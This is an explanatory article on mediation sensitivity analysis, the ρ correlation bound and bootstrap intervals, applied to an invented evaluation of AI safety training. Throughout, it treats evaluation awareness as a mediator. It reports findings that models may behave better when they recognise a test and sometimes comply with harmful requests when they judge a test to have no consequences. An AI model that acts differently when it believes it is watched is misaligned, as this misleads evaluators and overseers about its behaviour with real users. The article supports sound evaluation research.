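# Sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding in evaluations of AI safety interventions

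## What is being bounded: effects, mediators and hidden causes

Sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding is a family of statistical methods for judging how much a causal conclusion depends on having accounted for every common cause. When two quantities move together, a researcher adjusts for the shared causes on record and interprets the remaining association as an effect. A shared cause that nobody recorded, called an unmeasured confounder, could explain some or all of that association. The methods calculate how strong such a confounder would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Epidemiologists and social scientists have used them for decades. AI developers face the same problem when they test whether a safety measure improved a language model's behavior, and a harder version of it when they ask how the measure worked.

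### An invented evaluation

In a hypothetical evaluation, a developer has a base model and a version of it that has had safety training, which is further training meant to make the model refuse or defuse harmful requests. The developer sends the same 1,000 prompts to both versions. A grader gives each response two scores from 0 to 10, one for harm and one for test recognition, which is how strongly the response shows that the model takes the prompt for a test.

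With training, average harm falls from 6 to 4 and average test recognition rises from 3 to 6. Within each version, trained or untrained, both scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and responses that score one point higher on test recognition score, on average, 0.4 points lower on harm. The natural calculation is to multiply the 3-point rise in recognition by 0.4, so 1.2 points of the 2-point drop in harm seem to run through test recognition and the other 0.8 do not.

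The split matters because the trained model may hold back partly because it classifies the prompt as a test. If so, that part of the improvement may vanish with ordinary users, whose prompts don't look like tests. On the arithmetic above, a release decision should therefore be based on 0.8 points of improvement, well under half of what the evaluation measured.

The worry has some basis in real models. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, acknowledges that evaluations of whether a model acts against its developers' intentions depend on scenarios realistic enough for behaviour in them to indicate behaviour in deployment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also acknowledges that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated.

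Training can also raise recognition. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, had a second model grade responses for signs of recognition at successive training stages of Olmo3, an open model family. The share of responses with any such sign rose from 0.5% before fine-tuning to 3.7% after fine-tuning on example answers in the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the 32-billion-parameter model. These shares are small next to the invented rise of three points, and the fine-tuning was general, not aimed specifically at safety.

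A closer parallel comes second-hand, from the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. The speaker describes an experiment in the safety report for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which examined internal features that had grown more prominent during alignment training. Many of these features related to fake or suspicious content, and when researchers suppressed some of those, the model mentioned being tested less and misbehaved more. However, Heidari and colleagues call the wider evidence on whether awareness changes behaviour mixed, so a developer cannot assume that the effect through this route is large or negligible without estimating it.

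### Total, direct and indirect effects

T is the intervention, with T = 1 for the version with safety training and T = 0 for the version without. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) sets up the effect of a training stage in the same way, with T indicating whether the stage took place. Y is the outcome, here the harm score. M is the mediator, something the intervention changes that in turn changes the outcome, here test recognition. U is an unmeasured confounder, any unrecorded cause of two or more of T, M and Y.

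What "through" means needs potential outcomes, the values a variable would take under conditions that may never have occurred. M(1) is the test recognition a prompt would draw from the trained version, and M(0) the recognition it would draw from the untrained one. Y(t, m) is the harm score under training status t with recognition at level m. The notation also allows mixtures: Y(t, M(t′)) is the harm score under status t with recognition at the level it would have had under status t′. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, build their definitions on such mixtures. For a single prompt they come to this:

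Total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

Indirect effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

Direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

The term Y(1, M(0)) has a plus sign in one effect and a minus sign in the other, so it cancels when the indirect and direct effects are added, leaving the total effect. With the invented figures, averaged over prompts, this gives −2.0 = −1.2 + (−0.8). One can also split the total by changing recognition in the untrained version first and then switching the training on. The two splits agree when a point of recognition has the same effect on harm in both versions, an assumption used in the arithmetic above.

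An evaluation of a language model has one luxury that a trial on people lacks. The developer can run both versions on the same prompt and so observe Y(1, M(1)) and Y(0, M(0)) together, apart from the randomness in how a model samples its words. The middle term stays out of reach. Y(1, M(0)) is the harm the trained model would do if its recognition had stayed where the untrained model's was, and neither run produces that combination. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, points out that even an experiment that randomises both treatment and mediator cannot, in general, recover effects of this kind, because nobody can rerun history for the same subject. (How far a model's reruns get round this depends on what an experimenter can set inside it.)

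The direct effect may not be the part that carries over to ordinary use, for two reasons. First, it holds recognition at the untrained version's level on these prompts, an average of 3, whereas ordinary prompts might draw something near 0. If training works better or worse at low recognition, the figure for ordinary use will differ from 0.8. Second, M is a score that a grader assigns to text, so it can miss recognition that the response doesn't show. Heidari and colleagues compared such scores, prompt by prompt, with a signal of test awareness inside the model, and the rank correlation was below 0.19 in absolute value for all six models they examined. Any effect of training through recognition that leaves no trace in the response counts towards the direct effect, where it looks like sound behaviour.

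The direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, models that detect a test sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests because compliance seems to have no real consequences. If safety training made such a model recognise tests more often, the indirect effect would increase harm and partly cancel a direct effect that reduced it. The total effect would then understate the training's effect in ordinary use.

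### Sequential ignorability

Multiplying slopes gives the average indirect effect only under conditions. Imai and colleagues prove that it does so in a linear model if the effect of the mediator is the same with and without treatment and if an assumption with two halves, sequential ignorability, holds. Let X stand for the measured covariates, such as the topic and length of a prompt, and read ⊥ as "is statistically independent of". For every t, t′ and m:

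First half: {Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T | X = x

Second half: Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, X = x

In words, the first half requires that among prompts with the same measured covariates, which version answers has nothing to do with how much harm or recognition the prompt would draw. The second requires that among responses from the same version to prompts with the same covariates, the level of recognition is as good as random with respect to potential harm. (The assumption also requires every training status, and every level of recognition under it, to have some chance of occurring at each value of X.)

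The developer guarantees the first half by sending every prompt to both versions, so T cannot be related to anything about the prompts. Sending each prompt to one version at random would also make T unrelated to the prompts, on average. Comparisons without this control over T, such as between two models with different histories, raise other problems.

This design does not rule out confounding in the second half, the mediator's effect on the outcome. Imai, Keele and Tingley illustrate the gap in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis* with a field experiment that randomly assigned some of 1,801 unemployed workers to job-search workshops. The hypothesis was that the workshops eased depression by raising confidence in finding work. Because confidence was not randomly assigned, a cheerful temperament could raise it and protect against depression in both groups.

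In the evaluation, the obviousness of a prompt plays the role of temperament. Some prompts ask openly for something dangerous in the flat wording of a benchmark, while others hide the request in a plausible task. An obvious prompt is easier to take for a test, and it is also easier to refuse, whether or not the model takes it for a test, because the harm is plain. Obviousness therefore raises M and lowers Y, but the developer never scored the prompts for it.

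How much damage can this do? Suppose that test recognition has no effect on harm at all. Suppose also that a prompt one standard deviation more obvious than average scores 1.6 points higher on recognition and 1 point lower on harm, in both versions. The figures the developer computed come out exactly as before:

| | If recognition lowers harm | If only obviousness links the two |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average harm | −2.0 | −2.0 |
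| Change in average recognition | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Harm per point of recognition, within a version | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| True indirect effect | −1.2 | 0 |
| True direct effect | −0.8 | −2.0 |

The error arises when the analysis compares responses with equal recognition. A score of 4.5 is below average for the trained version, so its responses with that score come mostly from subtle prompts, while the same score is above average for the untrained version and comes mostly from flagrant ones. The analysis therefore compares the trained model on mostly hard cases with the untrained model on mostly easy ones. With these numbers, that lowers the estimated improvement by 1.2 points, from a true value of 2 to 0.8. Pearl states the general rule that randomising the treatment does not remove the correlation between the omitted causes of the mediator and those of the outcome, so adjusting for the mediator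 creates a spurious association between treatment and outcome.

Here the hidden cause makes the safety training look more dependent on test recognition than it is. A hidden cause could also have the opposite effect. Long, staged scenarios may both look like tests and give a model more chances to do harm, which would hide part of a real indirect effect. For a developer about to release a model, this second error is worse because it makes a fragile improvement look reliable.

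A developer who suspects that obviousness is a confounder can address it without sensitivity analysis. Raters could judge how obvious each prompt is afterwards, and the analysis could then include their ratings in X. Pearl shows that a covariate need not come before the treatment as long as the treatment does not affect it, and safety training does not alter the prompts. The developer could also subtract the untrained version's score from the trained version's score on each prompt. This removes the effect of any prompt characteristic that affects both versions' scores equally.

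A cause can still confound the comparison if it acts more strongly on one version than on the other, or if it varies from one response to the next. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) describes a cause of the second kind. A model might in effect settle on refusing before it writes anything, and that hidden state could produce both the remark about being tested and the refusal. Rating the prompts would not capture this state, because it can differ between responses to the same prompt.

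### Whether it worked, and by which route

Evaluators can easily confuse whether the intervention changed the outcome at all with how the change divides between routes. The total effect measures the first. Because the developer controls T, the total effect is the difference between two averages, which is −2.0 in both columns of the table. The hidden cause changes only how the effect divides between routes.

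The standard sensitivity analysis for mediation, which Imai and colleagues introduced, addresses only how the total effect divides into indirect and direct effects. Its parameter, ρ, is the correlation between the error terms of the mediator and outcome models. The derivation assumes the first half of sequential ignorability, which is that T is unconfounded given the covariates. Changing ρ changes the indirect and direct effects but not their sum. A developer who reports that a result "survives" a large ρ has therefore said something about the role of test recognition, but not about whether safety training reduced harm. If T may be confounded, the total effect needs a different analysis.

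A study can find evidence of an indirect effect without finding clear evidence of a total effect. Imai and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two versions of a news story about a Ku Klux Klan rally, one presenting it as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The estimated total effect of the public-order version, compared with the free-speech version, was −0.54 points on a seven-point scale of tolerance for the Klan. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.21 to 0.13, so the data do not rule out a total effect of zero. The estimated indirect effect through concern for public order was −0.51, with an interval from −0.97 to −0.05, which excludes zero.

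The direct effect shows the opposite pattern in a more recent paper, *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reports a total effect of 0.158 on students' exam scores and an indirect effect of 0.232 through their engagement with the exercises. Because the indirect effect exceeds the total, the direct effect is negative, at about −0.07. The paper's ρ analysis tests the claim that the gain came through engagement. It does not test the gain itself, which was estimated by comparing groups of students.

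### What the analysis can state

Under sequential ignorability, ρ is zero. The analyst relaxes that assumption by recomputing the indirect effect for values of ρ from −1 to 1. The break point is the value at which the effect reaches zero. The indirect effect keeps its sign unless a hidden cause links recognition and harm at least as strongly as the break point requires. The table's second column describes one cause that is just strong enough. A cause with weaker links to both recognition and harm, in the same directions, would not eliminate the indirect effect.

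The data used in the analysis cannot show whether such a cause exists. Imai and colleagues prove that in the linear model, without the second half of sequential ignorability, the observations are compatible with every value of ρ strictly between −1 and 1, and with an indirect effect of any size. Collecting more responses narrows the confidence interval around the estimate at each assumed value of ρ, but does not show which value is correct. Any argument that obviousness is too weak to matter therefore needs other evidence, such as ratings of the prompts or knowledge of how the developer chose them. The method also covers only hidden causes that training leaves unchanged. Training might, for example, alter the disposition to refuse that a model has before it writes anything, and ρ would not describe confounding by that disposition.

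### Use in AI evaluation so far

No published study appears to have applied this analysis, with ρ or a comparable parameter, to an AI safety intervention. Its use there is a proposal, though most of the components exist separately.

AI researchers already use mediation analysis. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) surveys its use in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, where the mediator is a component such as a neuron and the researcher sets its value directly. In *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024), the mediator is the chain of reasoning a model writes between question and answer. Hidden causes of the mediator are much less of a concern when the researcher sets its value, which may be why this work has made little use of sensitivity parameters.

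Sensitivity analysis has also been used in studies of model behaviour. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) examines which superficial cues sway a model when it compares two entities. It reports E-values, the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured confounder would need to have with both the cue and the answer to explain away their association. For one small model, the order in which the prompt listed the entities had an E-value of 3.28. The E-values for the entities' popularity were only about 1.1 to 1.6, so a weak confounder could explain that association. The study does not evaluate a safety intervention.

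Jonnalagadda's draft report is the closest to the invented evaluation. The intervention was a sentence announcing an evaluation, placed in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The outcome was refusal, and the candidate mediator was any explicit mention of being tested. In Qwen3-235B, an open reasoning model, the announcement raised refusal by 22 percentage points more on safety prompts where such a mention newly appeared than on those where it stayed absent. A replication on fresh prompts, with its analysis plan filed in advance, found a difference of −2 points, with an interval from −18 to +14. The replication was a sound check against a chance finding, but even a positive result could not have ruled out confounding, because a hidden decision to refuse would operate in both samples.

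In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) consider causal methods underrepresented in language model development. They list sensitivity analysis among the tools for measuring possible bias and suggest it as a research direction for data on human preferences between responses. The closest worked precedent for ρ is still the tutoring study, where the units of analysis are students. In a safety evaluation, the units are responses from a single training run to prompts the developer picked, so an analyst who borrows the method has to justify treating them as a sample from a wider population.

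## Computing the correlation bound

The sensitivity analysis that Imai and colleagues introduced uses six numbers. Five come from the two scores that the evaluation already records. The analyst supplies the sixth, the error correlation ρ, and tries a range of values for it.

From here on, the developer assesses a milder round of safety training than in the previous section, using the same two scores. The unit for each score is now its standard deviation among responses from the same version. Training lowers harm by 0.40 and raises test recognition by 0.50. Among responses from the same version, recognition and harm have a correlation of −0.30.

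### The procedure

1. Regress harm on training, which means fitting Y as a constant plus a slope times T by least squares. The slope, β1, is the total effect. The standard deviation of the residuals, the part of Y that T leaves unexplained, is σ1.
2. Regress test recognition, M, on T in the same way. The slope is β2 and the residual standard deviation is σ2.
3. Correlate the two sets of residuals, response by response. The result is r, the observed residual correlation.
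4. Choose a value of ρ between −1 and 1 and compute

Indirect effect = (β2σ1/σ2) · {r − ρ√[(1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²)]}

Subtracting the indirect effect from β1 gives the direct effect. Repeating step 4 over a range of ρ gives a curve for each.

With a single two-valued intervention, none of this needs regression software. β1 and β2 are the differences between the two versions' average scores, and each residual is a response's score minus the average for its version. Computing r from the pooled scores of all responses would be a mistake, because training shifts both scores and so adds to their correlation. In this example, pooling would give −0.33 instead of −0.30 (with equal numbers of responses from each version). If the developer has recorded covariates, such as a prompt's topic and length, they go into both regressions.

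### Where the formula comes from

The method assumes that two linear equations generate the scores:

M = α2 + β2T + ε2

Y = α3 + β3T + γM + ε3

Here γ is the effect of one unit of recognition on harm, so the indirect effect is β2γ and the direct effect is β3. The error ε2 contains every influence on recognition other than training, and ε3 contains every influence on harm other than training and recognition. A prompt's obviousness is part of both errors, and ρ is their correlation. If ρ is not zero, fitting the second equation by least squares gives a biased estimate of γ, because M is then correlated with ε3.

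The way round this is to remove M. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Y = (α3 + γα2) + (β3 + γβ2)T + (γε2 + ε3)

This is the regression in step 1. Its slope is β1 = β3 + β2γ, and its error is ε1 = γε2 + ε3. Because the developer controls T, least squares estimates this equation and the one for M correctly for any value of ρ. The remaining task is to recover γ from σ1, σ2 and r.

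Let σ3 be the standard deviation of ε3. Taking the covariance of ε1 with ε2 and dividing by σ2 gives

rσ1 = γσ2 + ρσ3

The variance of ε1 is

σ1² = γ²σ2² + 2γρσ2σ3 + σ3² = (γσ2 + ρσ3)² + (1 − ρ²)σ3²

By the covariance equation, the bracket that is squared equals rσ1. Hence (1 − r²)σ1² = (1 − ρ²)σ3², or σ3 = σ1√[(1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²)]. Putting this value into the covariance equation and solving for γ gives

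γ = (σ1/σ2) · {r − ρ√[(1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²)]}

and multiplying by β2 gives the formula in step 4.

If training changes recognition, the indirect effect is zero only when the expression in braces is zero, which requires ρ/√(1 − ρ²) = r/√(1 − r²). The function x/√(1 − x²) is strictly increasing between −1 and 1, so the only solution is ρ = r. The break point for the indirect effect is therefore r, which the developer already has from step 3.

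Kim (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation in Linear Models*, notes that the formula uses only variances and covariances, so the errors need not be normally distributed. The formula does assume that each one-unit increase in recognition has the same effect on harm, and that intervening on recognition leaves ε3 unchanged.

Kim also tried the formula on simulated data in which the true indirect effect was −0.32. In the runs with skewed errors, assuming ρ = 0 gave an average estimate of about −0.44 when the true ρ was −0.3 and about −0.20 when it was +0.3. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 51% and 16% of the time, respectively. With the correct ρ, they contained it about 95% of the time.

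### Two break points and two safety claims

For the running example, β1 = −0.40, β2 = 0.50, σ1 = σ2 = 1 and r = −0.30. Step 4 then gives these values:

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | +0.21 | −0.61 | −0.40 |
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.40 |
| 0 | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| +0.10 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| +0.30 | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
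| +0.46 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| +0.60 | −0.51 | +0.11 | −0.40 |

The last column never changes because the total effect comes from step 1, which uses neither M nor ρ.

At ρ = 0, the row that assumes sequential ignorability, 0.15 of the 0.40 improvement comes through test recognition. A negative ρ means that the hidden causes, on balance, move recognition and harm in opposite directions, as obviousness does. At ρ = −0.30, recognition has no effect on harm and the whole improvement is direct, so the claim that training works partly by making the model recognise tests fails. Below −0.30, recognition would make the model more harmful.

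Before releasing the model, a developer usually wants to make a different claim, that some of the improvement does not depend on the model recognising a test. That claim fails at ρ = +0.46, where recognition accounts for the entire improvement. A positive ρ means that the hidden causes move recognition and harm in the same direction. Long staged scenarios may be one such cause. Above +0.46, training has made the model more harmful at any fixed level of recognition, but more frequent recognition hides this. Mediation studies usually report only the break point of the indirect effect. An evaluation that does the same omits the value of ρ at which the developer's claim fails, which is the one relevant to release.

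Zero is also a lenient standard. If the developer requires a direct improvement of at least 0.10, the value to report is ρ = +0.30, where the direct effect is −0.10.

The indirect effect keeps its estimated sign as long as ρ lies on the same side of r as zero does. Imai and colleagues remark that a negative estimate guarantees a negative true effect as long as ρ is less than r, which holds when β2 is negative. In the running example β2 is positive, so the indirect effect is negative when ρ is *greater* than r.

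The break point can be far from zero even when the indirect effect is small or the data do not establish one. Because r does not depend on β2, training that raised recognition by 0.01 instead of 0.50 would have the same indirect break point of −0.30, but an indirect effect of only −0.003. In Kim's reanalysis of the job-search workshops, which used 899 participants, the ordinary least squares estimate of one version of the indirect effect on depression was −0.012, with an interval from −0.032 to 0.008, so the data did not rule out an effect of zero. The break point was still −0.231, with an interval from −0.334 to −0.122, because the link between confidence and depression was clear.

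Larger effects can also be more fragile. In the previous section's evaluation, where harm fell by 2 points, r was −0.40, so the indirect effect is slightly harder to explain away there than here. But the direct effect there reaches zero at ρ = +0.28 instead of +0.46, because recognition already accounted for 1.2 of the 2 points at ρ = 0.

### Why the data cannot choose a value of ρ

As the previous section reported, Imai and colleagues prove that the observations are compatible with every ρ strictly between −1 and 1. This is because, intercepts aside, the data determine five numbers (β1, β2, σ1, σ2 and r), while the model has six unknowns (β2, β3, γ, σ2, σ3 and ρ). For any ρ in that range, the other five unknowns can take values that reproduce the data exactly.

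In the running example, three of the possible combinations are:

| ρ | Effect of recognition on harm, γ | Direct effect, β3 | Residual SD of harm, σ3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0 | −0.30 | −0.25 | 0.95 |
| +0.46 | −0.80 | 0 | 1.08 |

All three produce the same averages, the same spreads and the same correlation. If the errors are normal, they produce the same distribution of scores in every detail, so no test of fit can separate them. At ρ = 0.99 the indirect effect would be about −3.5 and the direct effect about +3.1, and the linear model would fit just as well. (Scores that run from 0 to 10 put some limit on such extremes, but the linear model ignores it.)

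ρ cannot be estimated by regressing M on T, regressing Y on both T and M, and correlating the two sets of residuals. Least squares makes the residuals of the second regression uncorrelated with M and T, so the result is always exactly zero, whatever the true value of ρ. A developer who reports this zero has given no evidence against confounding.

Sequential ignorability implies ρ = 0, but ρ = 0 does not imply sequential ignorability, as Kim points out for errors that are not normal. Confounding from obviousness and from long staged scenarios could happen to cancel, leaving ρ near zero. The average effects estimated in the linear model would then be right by chance, and they might be wrong for another set of prompts with a different mix of the two.

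### Reading ρ as shares of variance

Few people have an intuition for a correlation between two error terms. Imai and colleagues offer a translation. Suppose a single unmeasured confounder U, which training does not affect, accounts for the whole correlation:

ε2 = λ2U + ε2′ and ε3 = λ3U + ε3′

where λ2 and λ3 are the strengths of its two links, and the remainders ε2′ and ε3′ are unrelated to U and to each other. Let R²M be the share of the variance of ε2 that U explains, and R²Y the share of the variance of ε3. Then

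ρ² = R²M × R²Y

and ρ is positive if U moves recognition and harm in the same direction, negative if it moves them in opposite directions.

The indirect effect in the running example reaches zero at ρ = −0.30, so the product of the shares has to be 0.09. Obviousness would produce that product if it explained 30% of the residual variance in both scores, or 60% in recognition and 15% in harm. If it explains less than 9% in either score, it cannot bring the indirect effect to zero, even if it explains all the residual variance in the other. For the direct effect to reach zero, the product has to be about 0.22. Obviousness would have to explain 46% of the residual variance in both scores, for example, and it cannot bring the direct effect to zero if it explains less than 22% in either.

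The confounder in the previous section's table, obviousness, can serve as a check. Its effects were 1.6 points on recognition and −1 point on harm, and recognition and harm each had a standard deviation of 2. Obviousness therefore explained 1.6²/2² = 64% of the residual variance in recognition and 1²/2² = 25% of that in harm. The effects have opposite signs, so ρ = −√(0.64 × 0.25) = −0.40. This equals that evaluation's r, which is why obviousness alone could reproduce the developer's figures.

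The outcome share is a share of the variance of ε3, and σ3 changes with ρ. At the indirect break point, σ3 equals σ1, so the share refers to the variance in harm that the developer observes within each version. At ρ = +0.46, the variance of ε3 is 1.16, larger than the observed 1.00, because the effects of recognition and the confounder partly cancel in the observed scores. A share of 46% then equals 0.54 units of variance, more than half of the observed variance. Someone who judges the plausibility of "46%" against the observed spread of harm scores will therefore consider a confounder that is slightly too weak.

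Imai and colleagues also give shares of the *original* variance, before training has explained any, which are smaller than shares of the residual variance. Training explains about 6% of the variance in recognition here, so 30% of the residual variance is 28% of the original. Published thresholds may use either measure.

ρ assumes throughout that nothing confounds T itself. Zhang and Ding (2022), in *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron–Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding*, drop that assumption by giving the confounder a separate partial correlation with the treatment, the mediator and the outcome. For an evaluation that sends every prompt to both versions, the extra parameter has little to do. Whether any real confounder is likely to reach 9% or 22% is a question about prompts and models, which a later section takes up.

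### The media-framing experiment

Imai and colleagues' fully worked example is the Ku Klux Klan news story from the previous section, where the estimated indirect effect on the 136 students' tolerance was −0.510 points. The public-order version of the story raised the mediator, the importance students gave to public order, by an average of 0.67 points.

The indirect effect reaches zero at ρ = −0.68. Its 95% confidence interval contains zero for values of ρ between −0.79 and −0.49, so a cautious reader would take −0.49 as the point where the effect can no longer be distinguished from zero. The paper describes the finding as relatively robust.

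They were considering political ideology as a confounder. Conservative students may care more about public order and also be more tolerant of the Klan. Such a confounder affects the mediator and outcome in the same direction, which makes ρ positive. Every positive ρ makes the indirect effect more negative than the estimate, so ideology of this kind could not explain away the finding, however strong the confounding. Similarly, in the safety evaluation, a developer who can defend a direction for the main confounder needs only the half of the curve where ρ has the corresponding sign.

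The paper's variance shares need to be recalculated before anyone uses them. At a break point of −0.68, the product of the shares is 0.68² = 0.46, so a confounder that explains less than 46% of the residual variance in either the mediator or the outcome cannot remove the effect. The paper gives 27.7%, which does not follow from its own formula. Its thresholds for original variance, 26.7% for the mediator and 14.7% for the outcome, seem to be scaled from that 27.7%.

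A second discrepancy is that Imai and colleagues' *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis* gives a break point of 0.48 for what appears to be this experiment. With the published group averages and standard deviations, solving the formula at ρ = 0 for r gives −0.510 × 1.76/(0.67 × 1.98), or about −0.68, which supports the original figure. If that figure is right, the printed 27.7% understates how robust the result is.

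The paper's appendix gives a more serious reason for doubt. Imai and colleagues split the mediator and the outcome into high and low at their medians and calculated bounds on the indirect effect without the linear model. They replaced ρ with a parameter that runs from 0 to 1. Within a treatment group, it caps how much students with high and low concern for public order may differ in the proportion of any one type, where a type is a full pattern of potential responses. The bounds included zero once this parameter reached 0.019 for one version of the indirect effect and 0.022 for the other. Imai and colleagues caution that the parameter's scale is hard to compare with that of ρ, but they conclude that much of the result's apparent strength could come from the assumption of linearity rather than from the data.

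The same could be true of the −0.30 and +0.46 in the running example. They are break points within a linear model of two grader scores, so a developer should at least plot harm against recognition in each version to check whether the relationship is roughly linear. *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026) develops bounds that don't assume a particular functional form, but the analyst still has to specify how strongly the mediator depends on the hidden confounder and how strongly that confounder affects the outcome, neither of which the data identify. The next section covers yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether the model complied, which need separate treatment.

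### When recognition matters more in one version

So far, the outcome equation has given a unit of recognition the same effect on harm in both versions. Safety training might well change that effect. For example, recognizing a test could make the trained model refuse but leave the untrained model's behavior unchanged. The equation then needs an interaction term, κTM, which makes the effect of recognition γ in the untrained version and γ + κ in the trained one.

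There are now two indirect effects, one for each version. Imai and colleagues show that the formula still applies if the analyst computes σ1, σ2 and r separately within each version and keeps β2 as before. Suppose r is −0.40 in the trained version and −0.20 in the untrained one, which average to the earlier −0.30, and all residual standard deviations are still 1.

| | Recognition acts as in the trained version | Recognition acts as in the untrained version |
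|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect at ρ = 0 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Its break point | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Matching direct effect at ρ = 0 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Its break point | +0.40 | +0.52 |

The middle column matches the definitions in the previous section. In that column, the direct effect's break point is +0.40, closer to zero than the +0.46 from the analysis without an interaction, so a developer who ignored the difference between versions would have overstated the safety margin.

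Imai and colleagues assume that ρ is the same in both groups. Kim's version of the formula allows a separate ρ for each group, though the worked examples set them equal. The effects in the middle column depend only on the trained version's ρ, so an analyst estimating them doesn't have to defend the assumption that the two are equal.

In the framing experiment, the two indirect effects were −0.57 and −0.45. A test for a difference between them gave a p-value of 0.238, so the authors went back to the simpler model. With 136 subjects, such a test can easily miss a real interaction. In the job-search study, the break points were −0.165 with the workshop and −0.245 without it, but the confidence intervals already included zero at correlations of about −0.06 and −0.09.

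### Intervals when each prompt is sampled many times

Sampling ten answers per prompt from each of the two model versions turns 1,000 prompts into 20,000 responses. Software that treats these responses as independent will report very narrow intervals, but they would be wrong because answers to the same prompt share its topic, wording and obviousness.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a sample from a larger population of possible prompts. The variance of an average score over n prompts with K answers each is then

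(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt/K)/n

Sampling more answers per question reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1, four answers per question halve the variance compared with one, and even unlimited answers would cut it by only two thirds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same distinction between noise from the model's sampling, which repeated answers reduce, and noise from the choice of questions, which they do not.

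Related prompts raise the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage roughly tripled the standard error. Safety evaluations often build many prompts from one template, and those prompts should be grouped in the same way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

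Miller handles repeated answers by averaging them within each prompt and analysing the averages. This leaves the slopes β1 and β2 unchanged but changes the correlation r. Suppose half of the residual variance in each score lies between prompts and half between answers to the same prompt, and that the correlation between recognition and harm is −0.50 across prompts but only −0.10 across answers to the same prompt. Over single responses, r is −0.30. Averaging ten answers per prompt removes most of the variation within prompts, and r becomes −0.46. The indirect effect at ρ = 0 then grows from −0.15 to −0.23, although the models and prompts are the same.

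The two analyses also concern different confounders. Averages mostly reflect causes that belong to the prompt, such as its obviousness. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes those causes and leaves only the ones that vary from answer to answer, such as a hidden decision to refuse. In the example, the comparison within prompts gives an indirect effect of −0.05 and a break point of −0.10. These figures differ enough from the main result to suggest that prompt characteristics produce much of the overall correlation, so they are worth reporting alongside it. Test recognition is a property of a response, so single responses are the natural unit for the estimate, and the intervals should account for the grouping of responses by prompt.

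The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, can do this:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random from the 1,000, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, keep all of its responses from both versions. If prompts come in families, draw whole families.
3. Recompute β1, β2, σ1, σ2 and r, and from them the direct and indirect effects at every ρ on the grid.
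4. Repeat a few thousand times, and at each ρ take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* likewise resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. Keeping both versions' responses together preserves the pairing, which matters because the two versions tend to find the same prompts hard. By Miller's formula, if two models' expected scores are equally spread and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference when there is no sampling noise, and a higher correlation cuts it further. (The paper prints a reduction of one third for this case, which does not follow from its formula.)

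Zhang and Ding also recommend the bootstrap because it remains valid when the linear model is only an approximation or when the spread of scores differs between groups. Safety training that pushes most harm scores towards zero would also narrow their spread. Kim's more elaborate estimator gains precision by estimating the shape of the errors, but it can be unreliable when the spread differs between groups. In a simulation with skewed errors, where the treated group's error variance was about 1.35 times the control group's, Kim's nominal 95% intervals for an indirect effect contained the true value 80% of the time, compared with 95% for intervals from ordinary least squares.

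If each prompt counts as one independent observation, the interval for r with 1,000 prompts runs from about −0.36 to −0.24. The evidence for an indirect effect would then disappear near ρ = −0.24 instead of −0.30. With 100 prompts, the interval runs from −0.47 to −0.11, and a fairly weak confounder would be enough to remove that evidence.

### One training run

Resampling prompts captures only the uncertainty that comes from prompts. The evaluation has one trained model and one untrained model. If the developer repeated the training with a different random seed or data order, β1 and β2 would be somewhat different, but one run cannot be used to estimate how much they would vary. Similarly, a trial with one school in each group cannot separate the effect of a teaching method from the effect of the school that used it.

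Variation between training runs could make the interval much wider. If the two versions' harm scores on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, sampling 1,000 prompts with one answer each would give an interval for the total effect of about −0.46 to −0.34. If the total effect also varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.15 (an invented figure), an interval for the training *method* would run from about −0.70 to −0.10, and more prompts or more answers per prompt would hardly narrow it.

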